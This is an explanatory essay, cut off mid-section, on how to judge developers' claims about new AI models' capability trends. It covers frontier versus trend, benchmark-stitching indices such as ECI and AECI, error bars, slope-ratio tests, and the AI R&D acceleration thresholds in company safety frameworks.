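# Ahead of its predecessors but on trend: how to judge claims about a new AI model's capabilities

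## What it means to lead and still be on trend

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote of its new language model, Claude Mythos 5, that it "advances the frontier while remaining on the established capability-over-time trend". The sentence stands in the conclusion on automated AI research in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A system card is the report in which a developer publishes its tests of a new model, and Anthropic issues one with every major release. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology; Mythos 5 goes without them to a small number of vetted partners.)

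Anthropic makes two claims in that sentence. The first is that Mythos 5 is more capable than every model the company trained before it, so it raises the company's capability frontier, the highest capability reached so far. The second is that capability is still rising at about the same rate as before. These claims are compatible. A child who grows six centimetres a year is taller on every birthday than ever before, even though the child's growth hasn't sped up. Similarly, if capability rises steadily, every new frontier model sets a record, so a record by itself is no evidence about the rate.

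Evidence about the rate of improvement has to come from a trend line fitted to the capability scores of successive frontier models over time. Anthropic's trend line starts with Claude 3 Opus and uses the company's own index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score per model.

### Four cases in one set of scores

Suppose a developer releases a new frontier model every six months, starting at month 0, and the first four score 100, 106, 112 and 118. The line through these scores rises one point a month, so it would reach 124 at month 24. The table shows four ways the next three models might turn out (all the numbers are invented).

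| Case | Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old trend line, extended | 124 | 130 | 136 |
| A model below the frontier, then a return to the line | 115 | 130 | 136 |
| New frontier models on the line | 124 | 130 | 136 |
| Level shift | 130 | 136 | 142 |
| Slope change | 130 | 142 | 154 |

A model that scores 115 when the best earlier one scored 118 may still be worth releasing, perhaps because it is cheaper to run. But it doesn't advance the frontier, so an analyst who fits the trend line only to frontier models will leave it out. A model that scores 124 both leads and is on trend, because it beats the old record by six points, exactly the gain the trend line predicts for that date.

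A level shift is a one-time jump after which progress continues at the old rate. The model at month 24 scores 130 instead of 124, and its successors stay six points above the old line. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress (an acceleration, if the rate rises). In this case, the developer gains twelve points every half-year instead of six, so the gap grows from six points to twelve and then eighteen. The slope ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it, which is 2 here.

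The level shift and the slope change both produce a score of 130 at month 24. No analysis of that score can tell them apart, so distinguishing them requires waiting for the next model's score.

Mythos 5 is a case of a level shift, though the phrase "remaining on the established capability-over-time trend" rather obscures this. In its detailed discussion of the index, Anthropic places Mythos 5 above the old trend line by about as much as Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April. It describes the new path as the old line "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump". So "on trend" means parallel to the old line, at a higher level. Someone who read only the executive summary, where Anthropic puts the model's capabilities "on the expected trendline of improvement", would probably picture a point on the original line.

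Two other Claude models from the same months, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, are on the old trend line but don't lead, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. In the invented numbers, they correspond to a model that scores 126 at month 26, two months after the frontier reached 130. Anthropic included both models on its chart but left them out of the slope calculation.

Anthropic uses the waiting argument above to argue for a level shift. If the jump to Mythos Preview had started an acceleration, with each model's gains feeding into the next, Mythos 5 should have landed further above the old line than its predecessor did. It landed about as far above. The reasoning is valid, but the two system cards are dated only two months apart, 7 April and 9 June. With the invented scores, a level shift gives 132 two months after the jump, and a doubled slope gives 134. After six months, the gap would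 be six points. One successor after two months is weak evidence against a slope change, particularly if the score has an error margin of several points.

Later models have strengthened the case for a slope change. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The faster period began before Mythos Preview, so it includes the April jump. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change of rate, but he thinks this explanation fails once the unreleased internal models are included. None of this makes Anthropic's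 June reading of its June data unreasonable, but it shows that the start of a slope change can easily look like a single step.

### Whose frontier and whose trend

"Frontier" and "trend" can each refer to one developer's models or to everyone's. In the June card, Anthropic writes of "our capability frontier" and of the most capable model "we have ever trained", and the trend line that matters for its conclusion runs through its own models. Anthropic also claims in the card that Mythos 5 has state-of-the-art scores on a very wide range of benchmarks. That claim is about the wider field and needs other evidence, because a developer in third place can advance its own frontier with every release without reaching the industry's.

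A developer's rate of progress can also differ from the industry's, so a developer that is catching up can seem to accelerate when its models are compared only with their predecessors. Suppose its best model scores 100 at the start of the year, the best model anywhere scores 118, and both top scores reach 130 by December. The developer has gained 30 points and the industry's frontier has gained 12. If the developer had been gaining 12 points a year until then, the slope ratio for its own trend is 2.5, while the industry's trend has not changed.

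*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's November estimate of a near doubling at Anthropic falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. The evidence of a speedup is therefore stronger for Anthropic than for AI as a whole. Including unreleased models changed the figure less. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was 1.9 because it included newer models that had not yet been released, according to Infobae.

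### Why Anthropic makes the claim

The claim matters for one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. That threshold concerns AI that automates research and development. The worry is that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress so much that every other danger arrives sooner and with less warning.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is likely related to the automation of AI research.

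Anthropic sets three conditions for dramatic acceleration. First, it must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", measured against both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Third, the acceleration must seem likely to increase if the trend continues.

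"Double the rate of progress" here means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, the computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate means roughly an 81-fold scaleup, not the 18-fold one you would get by doubling the multiplier. On an index that gains the same number of points for every ninefold scaleup, that year would bring twice the usual points, a slope ratio of 2.

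Doubling researchers' output is a lower bar than doubling the rate of progress, because twice as much research need not produce twice as much progress. The wording of version 3.0 could mean either. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the text to make clear that it means the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities.

The threshold connects the two halves of the June sentence. When a new model is weaker than one Anthropic has already cleared, the company can infer that the new model is also below the threshold, as it did for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 advanced the frontier, so Anthropic could not rely on that inference and had to test the threshold afresh. The statement about the trend is part of that assessment. If the pace of progress has not doubled, the acceleration Anthropic defined has not occurred, and nobody needs to determine what caused the progress. The company gave more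 weight to its experience of using Mythos 5 in daily work, where the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

Two months earlier, Anthropic could not argue that way, because its model's gains were above the previous trend, as its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview conceded. Anthropic had to argue from the causes of the gains instead, and attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Much of the appeal of an on-trend finding is that a developer doesn't have to make this harder argument.

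If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats, carry out systematic alignment assessments, and publish reports on all of this for outside review.

The words "or expect" limit what an on-trend finding can rule out. A trend line describes models that already exist, and the research behind them is older. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), rather than on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this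 model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

Earlier versions of the filing also bear on trend claims. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. By 2 November, Zinner reports, it had added that this had already occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raises the same possibility for the summer. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July, five weeks after the Mythos 5 card, had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

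### The thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls the same danger AI self-improvement and sets two levels for it. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This level measures help to researchers, which Anthropic deliberately excluded, and a model could reach it even if the trend line stayed straight. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, which is a slope ratio of 5. A developer whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's condition on pace but fall far short of OpenAI's for "Critical".

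The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to Anthropic's policy. Its acceleration level applies when developers have used AI to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Its automation level applies when AI could do all the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. These levels are nearly the same as Anthropic's dramatic acceleration and substitution. However, Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires that the speed-up has already happened, so a straight trend line would be direct evidence that the level has not been reached, whereas Anthropic can declare its own threshold met on the basis of a forecast.

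Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that a single minimum standard based on the rate of progress could cover the language of all three companies. They would quantify AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and then check whether a new model breaks it. They want such a standard because companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether anyone has crossed a threshold. Even if the companies agreed on this procedure, they would still need to agree on the baseline. OpenAI measures from 2024, while Anthropic uses the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI, so the same model could break one company's trend and fit the other's.

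## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

To draw such a baseline, an analyst needs scores that mean the same thing for a model from 2024 as for one from 2026. No single benchmark provides them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored by the share a model gets right. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that models come to score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Developers then move to a harder test, where scores start near zero, and the old series of scores ends.

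A single benchmark can't show which of two models is more capable if it is too hard or too easy for both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much stronger. OpenAI's far newer o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019.

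Ho and colleagues get around this by "stitching" benchmarks together with a method close to item response theory (IRT), which estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale. Schools use IRT to compare students who sat different exams. The comparison works if enough other students sat both exams, because their results show how much harder one exam is than the other.

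### One curve for every model and benchmark

The method assumes that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a single difficulty, measured on the same scale. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and e is the constant 2.718. The formula gives an S-shaped (logistic) curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a more capable one should score higher, and a less capable one lower.

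The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that midpoint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points on Epoch's public index. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to get from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply than WeirdML does, but over a shorter range of the index.

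The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, and so every predicted score. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore pick one benchmark, WinoGrande, as an anchor and give it difficulty 0 and slope 1. Their estimates changed very little when they tried other anchors. For its public index, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This doesn't affect a slope ratio, because shifting the scale leaves every slope unchanged and stretching it multiplies all of them by the same factor.

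### An example with two models and two tests

Suppose an older and a newer model are both scored on two tests. Test A is the anchor, with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and test B is new. All numbers are invented and rounded.

| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 73% | 27% |
| Newer model | 95% | 50% |

You can calculate a model's capability from its score by inverting the curve, which gives α(C − D) = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score and ln is the natural logarithm. On test A, α is 1 and D is 0, so the result is the capability. The older model's 73% gives ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and the newer model's 95% gives ln(0.95/0.05), or about 3.

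Test B has two unknowns, its difficulty D and its slope α, and the two models' scores determine both. The older model's 27% gives α(1 − D) = −1, and the newer model's 50% gives α(3 − D) = 0, so test B has difficulty 3 and slope 0.5.

Now a third model comes out, and its developer runs only test B, where the model scores 73%. Solving 0.5 × (C − 3) = 1 gives it a capability of 5. On test A it would have scored about 99%, which would have looked nearly equal to the newer model's 95%. Its score on test B shows that it is as far ahead of the newer model in capability as the newer model is ahead of the older one.

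With real data there are many more scores than unknowns, and no set of capabilities and difficulties fits every score exactly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Because the method depends on overlap between benchmarks, they left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

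### How much one number can capture

Benchmarks agree to a surprising extent, though no single number fully describes a model. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Ho and colleagues could predict scores fairly well from their curve, with an average R² of 0.81 (where 1 would be perfect) on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Their capability scores also track METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The R² with time horizon is 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks.

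The exceptions matter when a company has its own index. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Claude models would therefore look better on an index made mostly of programming tests than on one made mostly of image tests, even if whoever chose the tests didn't intend to favour them.

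The method also falls short of full IRT, which uses the result on each question. Ho and colleagues used only the average score on each benchmark, because question-level results are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight in the fit, even though no model has answered a new question.

A less obvious assumption is the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve). Going from 90% to 95% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 55% on the straight line, but 3.7 times as much on the logistic curve. The fits are too close to show which shape is right, so it is unclear how much capability a few extra points near the ceiling represent. This matters for a new frontier model because it scores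 near the ceiling on many of its tests.

### Why the newest model is hard to place

Near the ceiling, a test also carries little information. Suppose that a test has n questions and a model's expected score is p. As p approaches 100%, the curve flattens: its steepness is α × p(1 − p), so a gain in capability raises the score less. Luck moves the score less too, since the variance of the score is p(1 − p)/n. But the flattening is the stronger effect. To combine the two, statisticians square the steepness and divide it by the variance, which gives the information that the test carries about the model's capability:

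information = n × α² × p(1 − p)

At a score of 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25. At 95% it is 0.0475, about a fifth as much, and at 99% it is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much. On a test with 100 questions and a slope of 0.1 on Epoch's scale, the standard error of the capability estimate is 2 index points for a model that scores 50%, 4.6 points for one that scores 95%, and 10 points for one that scores 99%.

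Epoch's two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, show the same effect with real slopes. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at about 162 on the public index. By the formula, a model at that level should score around 97% on ARC-AGI and 80% on WeirdML. Each ARC-AGI question then gives only about a tenth as much information as it would about a model at 145, while each WeirdML question gives about two-thirds as much.

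Fitting by least squares discounts high scores even more. An error of one percentage point counts the same everywhere on the curve, so a score of 50% has about 28 times as much influence on the capability estimate as a score of 95% on a benchmark with the same slope. Epoch AI now assumes that scores become less noisy towards 0% and 100%, which brings the ratio back to about five. Under either method, dozens of nearly perfect scores add little, so the estimate for a frontier model depends mainly on the few tests that are still hard for it.

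Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks in its set were too easy for the model, and the company says this is why the model's score is more uncertain. It calls the supply of benchmarks at the frontier a bottleneck.

New, harder tests help, but not immediately. Most scores on a new test are low, and the curve is as flat near 0% as near 100%. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If one model then does well on such a test, the model may be very capable or the test may be easier than it seemed from earlier scores, and there are few other results to show which.

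The frontier model doesn't always have the widest error bar, however. In Epoch's index, the 90% interval is 9.3 points wide for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 6.4 points wide for Fable 5. The width also depends on how many tests a model was run on, how steeply scores on those tests rise with capability, and how far the model is from the two anchors.

### The public index and Anthropic's version

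The public version of the method is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks and has public code, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scores come from Epoch's own test runs, independent leaderboards and, mainly for older benchmarks, developers' reports. Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. A model's ECI is the mean of the plausible values for its capability. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

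Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the Mythos Preview system card. The AECI uses Epoch's implementation and adds Anthropic's internal test results to Epoch's data. The April fit covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic treats each configuration of a model (with and without written-out reasoning, for example) as a separate model and uses the highest-scoring configuration for its trend line.

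Only a small number of models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the external ones. In the invented example, two models took both tests, and test B's position depended entirely on them. If one of them were unusually good at test B, every model tested only on B would be in the wrong place on the scale. Anthropic calls its link sparse and warns that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores. The sparse link mostly affects comparisons between Claude and other companies' models. It should matter less for a trend line through Claude models alone, if the older and newer ones have taken many of the same internal tests.

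Outsiders can apply the same method to public scores, but they can't recompute the AECI without Anthropic's private results. They also can't see how the company divides its tests into benchmarks, which affects the weights. For example, ten separate programming benchmarks count for more than one benchmark containing the same tasks.

### Why old scores change

Since the fit estimates all capabilities and difficulties together, a model's capability score can change even if nobody retests it. Suppose the newer model's score on test A in the example is corrected from 95% to 97%. Its capability rises from 3 to about 3.5. Test B's difficulty also rises to 3.5, and its slope falls to 0.4. The third model's capability rises from 5 to 6, even though it was never tested on A.

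With hundreds of scores, one correction has much less effect, and Epoch AI expects such shifts to be slight. For example, OpenAI's o3 has 146.8 points in one of Epoch's tables and 147.1 in another, though the difference may be partly due to the change of method. Larger shifts are more likely at the frontier. When later models start to do well on a hard benchmark, its estimated difficulty should fall, and so should the estimated capability of earlier models whose scores depended on that benchmark.

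Old AECI scores can move in the same way whenever Anthropic refits its index with new models and tests. The difference between a score in an earlier system card and one in a later card therefore reflects recalibration as well as progress. Comparing scores from the same card is safer.

Later data can also change the shape of a trend, since a jump that looked large at the time may shrink once harder tests exist. Anthropic tried to account for this with a "walk-forward" analysis, refitting the index at each past release date using only the data available then. This let it check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

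### What the error bars cover

To draw the AECI's error bars, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. A model's bar covers the middle 95% of its 100 scores. A wide bar means the score depends heavily on which benchmarks are in the set.

Readers usually take a 95% interval to show how much the score would vary if Anthropic had collected a different set of benchmarks of the same kind and size. The refits vary less than that because any two of them share about four-fifths of their benchmarks.

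The size of the difference is easy to work out if the capability score is a plain average. Suppose that there are n benchmarks and their results have standard deviation s. Across independent sets of n benchmarks, the average has a variance of s²/n. If you instead draw m of the n benchmarks without replacement, so that no benchmark appears twice, the variance of the average is

(s²/m) × (1 − m/n)

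The factor 1 − m/n is there because the pool is finite. If you drew every benchmark each time, the average would never change. With m = 0.8n, the variance is (s²/0.8n) × 0.2, or a quarter of s²/n, so the standard deviation of the average is half what it should be. For 100 benchmarks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correct 95% range is about ±2 points, but the refits give about ±1.

The width of the bars also depends on the fraction of benchmarks drawn for each refit, which is arbitrary. Refits on 90% of the benchmarks would give bars a third of the correct width, and refits on 50% would give the correct width. Refits on 80% give bars half the correct width, so they need to be doubled. If Anthropic instead drew the 80% with replacement, so that a benchmark could appear several times in one refit, the bars would be about 12% too wide.

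The Mythos Preview card doesn't say whether Anthropic drew with replacement or rescaled the result. "Subsample" normally means a draw without replacement, so unless Anthropic rescaled the bars, a cautious reader should assume they are about half as wide as they should be. The factor of two is only approximate for the AECI, which behaves more like a weighted average than a plain one. For a frontier model, most of the weight may fall on a few hard tests. If there were five such tests, about a third of the refits would include all five.

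For indexes that cover a single domain, such as mathematics, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a bootstrap that draws as many results as the model has, with replacement, and refits the model's capability. This gives an interval of roughly the correct width without rescaling. For the general index, Epoch takes a 90% interval directly from the Bayesian fit. The two anchor models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

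The two companies' bars are therefore hard to compare by eye. For the same underlying uncertainty, an unrescaled 95% bar from Anthropic would be only about 60% as wide as a 90% bar from Epoch, although a 95% bar should be wider. The bars in the paper by Ho and colleagues instead show how far a model's capability has to move before the fit gets 5% worse, which has no direct interpretation as a probability.

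Even a correctly scaled error bar covers only part of the uncertainty. Every refit draws from the same pool of benchmarks, so if the pool favours one kind of skill, all 100 refits will too. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the selection of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Benchmarks also come in families. Ten variants of one programming test provide much less evidence than ten independent benchmarks, so dropping them one at a time understates the uncertainty. Anthropic therefore also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reports that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable.

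The bars can make the evidence for a gap between two models look weaker than it is. When a refit leaves out a test on which all Claude models do badly, their scores rise together and the gaps between them barely change. Two bars can therefore overlap even if the newer model is ahead in nearly every refit. To judge a gap, an analyst should calculate it in each refit and look at the spread of the 100 results, again doubling the spread if the draws were without replacement.

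## Testing whether the trend has bent

To tell whether a gap between two models means the trend has changed, an analyst has to compare the gap with the gain the old rate would have produced over the same period. Anthropic introduced such a test in April 2026, in the same system card as its index.

### How Anthropic calculates the slope ratio

Anthropic starts with each model's highest score on the Anthropic ECI (AECI) across all the settings it was tested in, such as different effort levels. It then orders the models by date and drops any that doesn't score higher than all its predecessors.

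Next, Anthropic picks one of the remaining models as the breakpoint and fits two straight lines that meet at its date, t₀:

score = a + b × t before the breakpoint

score = a + b × t + c × (t − t₀) after it

Here b is the slope before the breakpoint and b + c is the slope after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. Because the result depends on the breakpoint, Anthropic repeats the calculation with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest.

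For Mythos Preview, the slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the slopes behind both figures. The low figure comes from placing the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, with the pace rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. The high figure comes from placing it at Claude Opus 4.6, with the pace rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The test in Anthropic's policy is whether the pace has doubled, so the result depends on the breakpoint.

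Anthropic checked the result by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models, and by running the walk-forward refits, which show whether earlier models also looked like breaks when they were new. It published no slope ratios from these checks. It calls the ratio relatively stable when describing the method, but writes in its conclusion that the degree of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes". Perhaps nearly every variant showed an upward bend, but the bends differed a lot in size. In that case, there is good support for an upward bend but little for any particular estimate of its size.

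Keeping only the highest score also biases results slightly upward, because the highest score is often a lucky one. If a model had four equally capable settings, and each score had an independent error of 2 points, the best of the four would be about 2 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, since one model's settings are likely to share most of their errors. A constant bias wouldn't affect the slope, but the slope would be too high if newer models came with more settings than older ones.

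### What one jump does to the ratio

Suppose that progress continues at the old slope s, except that one new model lands J points above the old line. If the breakpoint model is on the line and came out T years earlier, the gain since then is s × T + J. Dividing this by the expected gain, s × T, gives

slope ratio = 1 + J/(s × T)

The analyst's choice of breakpoint determines T, and a shorter T gives a higher ratio.

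Anthropic's figures for J and s are in its card for Claude Opus 4.7, which a reader quotes in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*. A line through the company's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 has a slope of 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 61 days after Opus 4.6 and 134 days after the Opus 4.5 card, which is dated 24 November 2025. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical breakpoint eight months back.

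| Breakpoint | Expected gain at the old slope | Gain including the jump | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, 61 days earlier | 2.3 points | 8.1 points | about 3.6 |
| Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier | 5.0 points | 10.8 points | about 2.2 |
| A model eight months earlier | 9.1 points | 14.9 points | about 1.6 |

A single jump therefore gives a wide range of ratios even if the underlying rate never changes. Anthropic's figures of 4.3 and 1.86 are somewhat further apart than 3.6 and 2.2. One reason is that the scores had changed, so the old slope up to Opus 4.6, which should cover the same models in both cases, was 15.7 in the April fit and 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card. Another is that with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the second line also has to pass near Opus 4.6, which pulls it down a little.

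The third breakpoint is harder to explain by a jump alone. It was presumably a model older than Opus 4.5, so a jump alone should have given it a ratio well below the one for Opus 4.5, as in the last row. But Anthropic reports no ratio below 1.86. Errors in a few scores could explain this, or the pace may have already risen before Mythos Preview, which would fit METR's later estimate of faster progress since October 2025.

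A short window also magnifies errors. If Mythos Preview's score is 2 points too high, the ratio is 0.9 too high with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, but only 0.4 too high with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5.

The LessWrong article bases its headline on the highest ratio. Two months at 4.28 times the old pace amount to about 8.6 months of progress. The article also reads a gain of about eight points off Anthropic's chart, which would be roughly six months of progress at the old pace. If the pace stayed about three times as high, it continues, METR's time horizon would double every month instead of every three, and by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete tasks that take people years. The article describes this as unlikely and Mythos Preview as probably an outlier. I'd add that a ratio produced by a jump doesn't measure a lasting rate, so it can't support this extrapolation.

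Even the order of releases affects the ratio, because Anthropic drops every model below the frontier. It dropped Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored lower. If Opus 4.7 had come out a few days before Mythos Preview instead, it would probably have set a record and entered the fit. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the second line would then have passed between two scores from almost the same date, Opus 4.7's at 1.0 point above the old line and Mythos Preview's at 5.8. The ratio would have been about 2.5 instead of 3.6.

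### Why one new score can't settle the question

The formula also works in reverse. Mythos Preview's 5.8 points above the old line could come from a one-time jump, from a pace 2.2 times the old one since Opus 4.5, or from a pace 3.6 times the old one since Opus 4.6. In general, if L is the size of a level shift and c is the increase in the slope, the distance above the old line is

distance = L + c × T

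One new model gives one equation with two unknowns, the jump L and the change in slope. The two-piece fit avoids this problem by leaving out L. Its two lines have to meet at the breakpoint, so any jump shows up as a change in slope.

A second model helps distinguish a one-time jump from a faster pace. Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview by 63 days. If progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace, Mythos 5 should again have been 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the pace had been 2.2 times the old one since Opus 4.5, it should have been about 8.5 points above the line. If the pace had been 3.6 times the old one since Opus 4.6, it should have been about 11.8 points above. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was above the line by about as much as Mythos Preview.

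The strength of this evidence depends on the errors in the scores. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.8 points. The steepest path misses by 6 points, or about two standard errors, so Mythos 5's score is fairly good evidence against it. The path with a ratio of 2.2 misses by only 2.7 points. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether the pace had roughly doubled, which is the question in Anthropic's policy.

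Greater model size is a plausible cause of a one-time jump. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's position above the trend to its extra size, and cites as support that Opus 4.7 is almost exactly on the old line. A developer benefits once from moving to a larger class of model, and progress could then return to the old rate.

### How long one developer has to wait

If scores may have jumped, the old trend line no longer shows where the new path starts, so the analyst has to measure progress from the first model after the jump to a later one. Over T years, a developer gains 13.6 × T points at the old slope and 27.2 × T points at double that slope, a difference of 13.6 × T points.

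Anthropic's 95% bars for its newest models extend roughly 4 points either way, so the standard error is about 2 points. The gain between two models then has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. For the usual 95% test, the two cases have to differ by 1.96 times that, or 5.5 points. They diverge by 13.6 points a year, so this takes 5.5/13.6 = 0.41 years, or about five months from Mythos Preview, which is early September 2026. If Anthropic's bars are half as wide as they should be, it takes about ten months, until early February 2027.

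The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The old slope is known exactly. This is nearly harmless, because eight scores spread evenly over two years, each with a standard error of 2 points, determine the slope to within about one point a year.
- The pace doubles at once, on the day the first model comes out. A gradual acceleration would take longer to detect.
- The second model comes out just when the analyst needs it.
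- The errors of the two scores are independent. Claude models share some of their errors, so the wait could be shorter.

After five months, the test has only an even chance of detecting a doubled pace, because the average gain would be right at the limit and the measured gain would fall short about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about seven months, or fourteen with the larger errors.

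Releasing more models in the meantime does little to shorten the wait. A third model exactly halfway between the other two adds nothing to the estimate of the slope, because its score can raise or lower the fitted line but can't tilt it. Two models, at one-third and two-thirds of the way, shorten the wait by only about 5%.

This delay matters because Anthropic uses the slope ratio to rule out acceleration by AI, on the grounds that if the overall pace hasn't accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it. This reasoning is sound, but it requires a test that would have detected an acceleration. In the first five months after the pace doubled, the test would more often than not find nothing unusual, and by then the developer would have made as much progress as it used to make in ten months.

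### Simulations with sixty models a year

With more models, an analyst can detect a doubling in the rate of progress sooner. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data, where they knew the true trend. In their example, 600 models appear between 2020 and 2030, or about five a month. Capability rises at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and twice as fast after that, with random scatter around the trend. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a constant rate over the same decade. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between about 5% and 95% count.

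Ho and colleagues then analysed these scores as if they didn't know the truth. They estimated every model's capability, focused on the frontier models and fitted a two-piece line. Unlike Anthropic, they let the fit determine the breakpoint. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a set threshold.

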